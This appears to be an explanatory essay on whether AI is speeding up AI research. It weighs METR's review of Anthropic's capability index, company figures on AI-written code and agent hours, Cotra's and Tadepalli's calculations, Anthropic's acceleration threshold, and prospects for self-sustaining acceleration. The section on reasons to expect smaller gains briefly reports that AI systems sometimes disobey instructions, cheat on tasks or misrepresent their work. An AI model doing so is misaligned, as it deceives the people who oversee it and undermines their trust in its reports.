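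The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit all the recorded scores, so a model can have a score without taking every test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores from the earlier period and another to those from the later period, then compares their slopes. If models had gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9.

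METR estimates the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Recent internal models make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

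METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon.

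Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. The public can judge the 1.9 figure against the ranges around it, but has to take the 80% largely on trust. METR's staff may well be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

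### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% by September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing.

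Output per person rose even more sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The filing puts the figure for the third quarter at more than 45 times, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Still, if research had sped up as much as code output, it would have become more than five times as fast in a single quarter, far outside METR's range for the whole year. Anthropic says even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

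Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain in a March poll of 130 people, and the company expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. Such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

A newer measure covers research as well as code. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*; the others cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The 26% is based on ratings by Anthropic's own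 models. If they overrate AI work, the figure may be too high, although a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the figure leaves out part of the gain.

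Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

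Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, with access to the outcome of each session, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time, and the one from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, 51% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models have become better at avoiding some human mistakes, but choosing a research programme requires much more than that.

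In mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday its research staff put in, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). As recently as May, agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

An hour of agent running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, however. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims for a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. It also reports that each active experimenter was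 running more experiments than at any time since January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown greatly over that period, so the increase is not all due to AI. The company warns that overall progress will probably lag behind all of these numbers.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours: 50 to write the code and 50 to choose the experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. AI now writes 90% of the code, and the coding takes 10 hours. The project takes 60 hours, so each researcher finishes 1.67 times as many projects in the same time. Because code is quicker to write, each project also includes 4.8 times as much, with the extra code going into tests, tools and charts. Code per researcher therefore rises eightfold (1.67 × 4.8).

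Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power count equally, and the supply of computing power has grown no faster than before, software improves √1.67, or about 1.29, times as fast. Capability also grows through larger training runs. If software and larger training runs each used to provide half of that growth, and the contribution from training runs continues at the same rate, capability grows (1.29 + 1)/2, or about 1.15, times as fast.

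| Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Code per researcher | 8 times as much |
| Projects per researcher | 1.67 times as many |
| Speed of software progress | 1.29 times as fast |
| Growth in capability | 1.15 times as fast |

All five figures describe the same imaginary company, so someone could truthfully report either that AI had multiplied its output by eight or that AI had barely changed its progress.

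Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies a similar argument to the eightfold rise in code. If work other than coding took up half of people's time and could not be sped up, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. So either AI has sped up much of the other work too, or people now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Both are probably true at Anthropic, whose staff say they now use Claude to build exploratory tools and clear up old problems.

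### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, runs the same calculation backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If capability grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast. If software and training compute contributed equally at the start, software has to improve three times as fast, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If labour and experimental compute also contribute equally to software progress, tripling its speed through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour.

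The gain needed then grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally reported about a twelvefold gain. The agreement is encouraging, but the first figure is a guess and the second is the kind of self-report that METR has warned about.

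Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that experimental compute did not also speed up. If compute had also tripled relative to its old trend, a threefold gain in labour would have been enough, rather than a ninefold one. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In the model Tadepalli borrows, labour has a weight of 0.55 and experimental compute 0.45. If both grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

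METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because the chips used to test ideas are a separate input from those used to train the final model. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic expanded its experiments in this way. An incentive to expand them is weaker evidence than a record of having done so, but OpenAI's remark about its own growing supply of chips suggests that this is a real possibility. The distinction also matters for an explosion driven by software alone, because the extra chips would be an outside input even if AI made them worth buying.

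### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when automation, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

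In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

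The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, and it mattered only because the policy attached consequences to reaching 2. In early November Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had. It said it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on current models. The policy allows this because it counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. The statement is important as a sign of what the company believes is coming, but it adds little to METR's evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

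### Reasons to expect smaller gains

Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, but they list serious weaknesses in today's systems. The systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and people then have to step in. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that do well on tests may also not make people more productive in real work.

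None of this contradicts METR, which measured how fast the models are improving. Models can fall short of an experienced researcher and still be improving twice as fast as earlier ones did. But AECI is built from test scores, and gains on tests may be larger than gains in useful research. The weaknesses are also a reason to treat Anthropic's 26% with caution, because the models that supplied the ratings may miss cases where another copy has misrepresented its work.

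Faster coding can also move the delay elsewhere. Narayanan reported that teams whose AI writes nearly all of their code release software only moderately faster. One likely cause is human review, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of the code. Anthropic's staff also produce far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes are useful, but they did not move Anthropic's research forward by four years, because the company would not have assigned anyone to spend that long on them.

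AI research may gain more from faster coding than ordinary software development does. A new app needs users who want it, but a faster training method is valuable as soon as it works, and a program can often check whether it works.

### What researchers expected

Before most of the acceleration took place, researchers disagreed about how far it would go. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were from other companies and non-profits.

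Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI would first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and eventually run whole projects. They accepted that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies.

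That split has at least two possible explanations: insiders saw stronger models and better data, but they had also chosen to work at companies that expect rapid progress. The interviews cannot separate the two. METR's findings suggest that the insiders had noticed something real, although a doubling of the pace is far short of what "explosive" usually means.

The sample is too small and too unusual to represent the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed. They found candidates through recommendations and through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the participants had probably thought about the subject more than most. That also makes their arguments more informative than the percentages. One participant expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to "try to remove the humans". Seventeen expected AI companies or governments to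 increasingly reserve the most advanced research systems for their own use. A year later, METR needed Anthropic's internal models to see the acceleration clearly.

### From a speed-up to a self-sustaining acceleration

Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. That doesn't show whether progress can now keep speeding up without more chips and people. Suppose, as before, that models gained 10 points a year on an index, or 2.5 a quarter, until October 2025 and then gained 19 points in the following year. Those 19 points could have been spread over the year in very different ways.

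| Quarter | Steady | Rising | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.75 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Second | 4.75 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Third | 4.75 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 4.75 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Total | 19 | 19 | 19 |

In the last column, progress has already returned to its old pace. A single straight line through the year shows only the average pace, so it is a poor way to tell these cases apart, particularly when only a few models come out each quarter and the scores are noisy. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the fading case, but Anthropic redacted the details.

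Even the rising column would not be enough if the company had kept adding chips at a rising rate. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) therefore separates three links in the loop. A better model has to supply more research labour, more labour has to increase total research effort even if chips for experiments are scarce, and more effort has to produce a still better model. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed and the third is slightly stronger.

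The second link is the uncertain one. Davidson argues that extra labour doubled progress while computing power grew no faster than before, which rules out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel nearly all of the benefit. If Tadepalli is right that experimental compute also surged, this argument is much weaker. Davidson also thinks that a chip shortage could still slow progress later, and that an intelligence explosion is far from certain on this evidence. Fully automated research might double or triple the pace of progress and then accelerate it no further.

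Before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the benefit of each new model was below the roughly 15% per point that the loop needs to sustain itself, and Naam's estimate was much lower. METR's result makes the lower estimates harder to defend, but it doesn't provide a new one, which would require separate figures for labour and experiments.

AI companies already hold most of the data that could show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Chan and colleagues want them to report the pace of algorithmic progress and how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. With several consecutive quarters of these figures, an outsider could subtract the effect of extra chips and staff and see whether the remaining pace of progress was still rising. The tests used to measure progress would have to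 be hard enough that the best models were not already near the top score.

A company could measure the first link directly by giving similar teams the same chips and different generations of model. If teams with the newest model worked ten times as fast as they would without AI, and teams with the previous one five times as fast, the first link would clearly be strong. The company would then have to compare this speedup with its overall pace of progress. By Cotra's reasoning, the benefit from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. If the benefit doubled and the pace stayed the same, the extra labour would only be making up for harder problems. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would also rise, and faster growth in chips or staff would not explain the rise.
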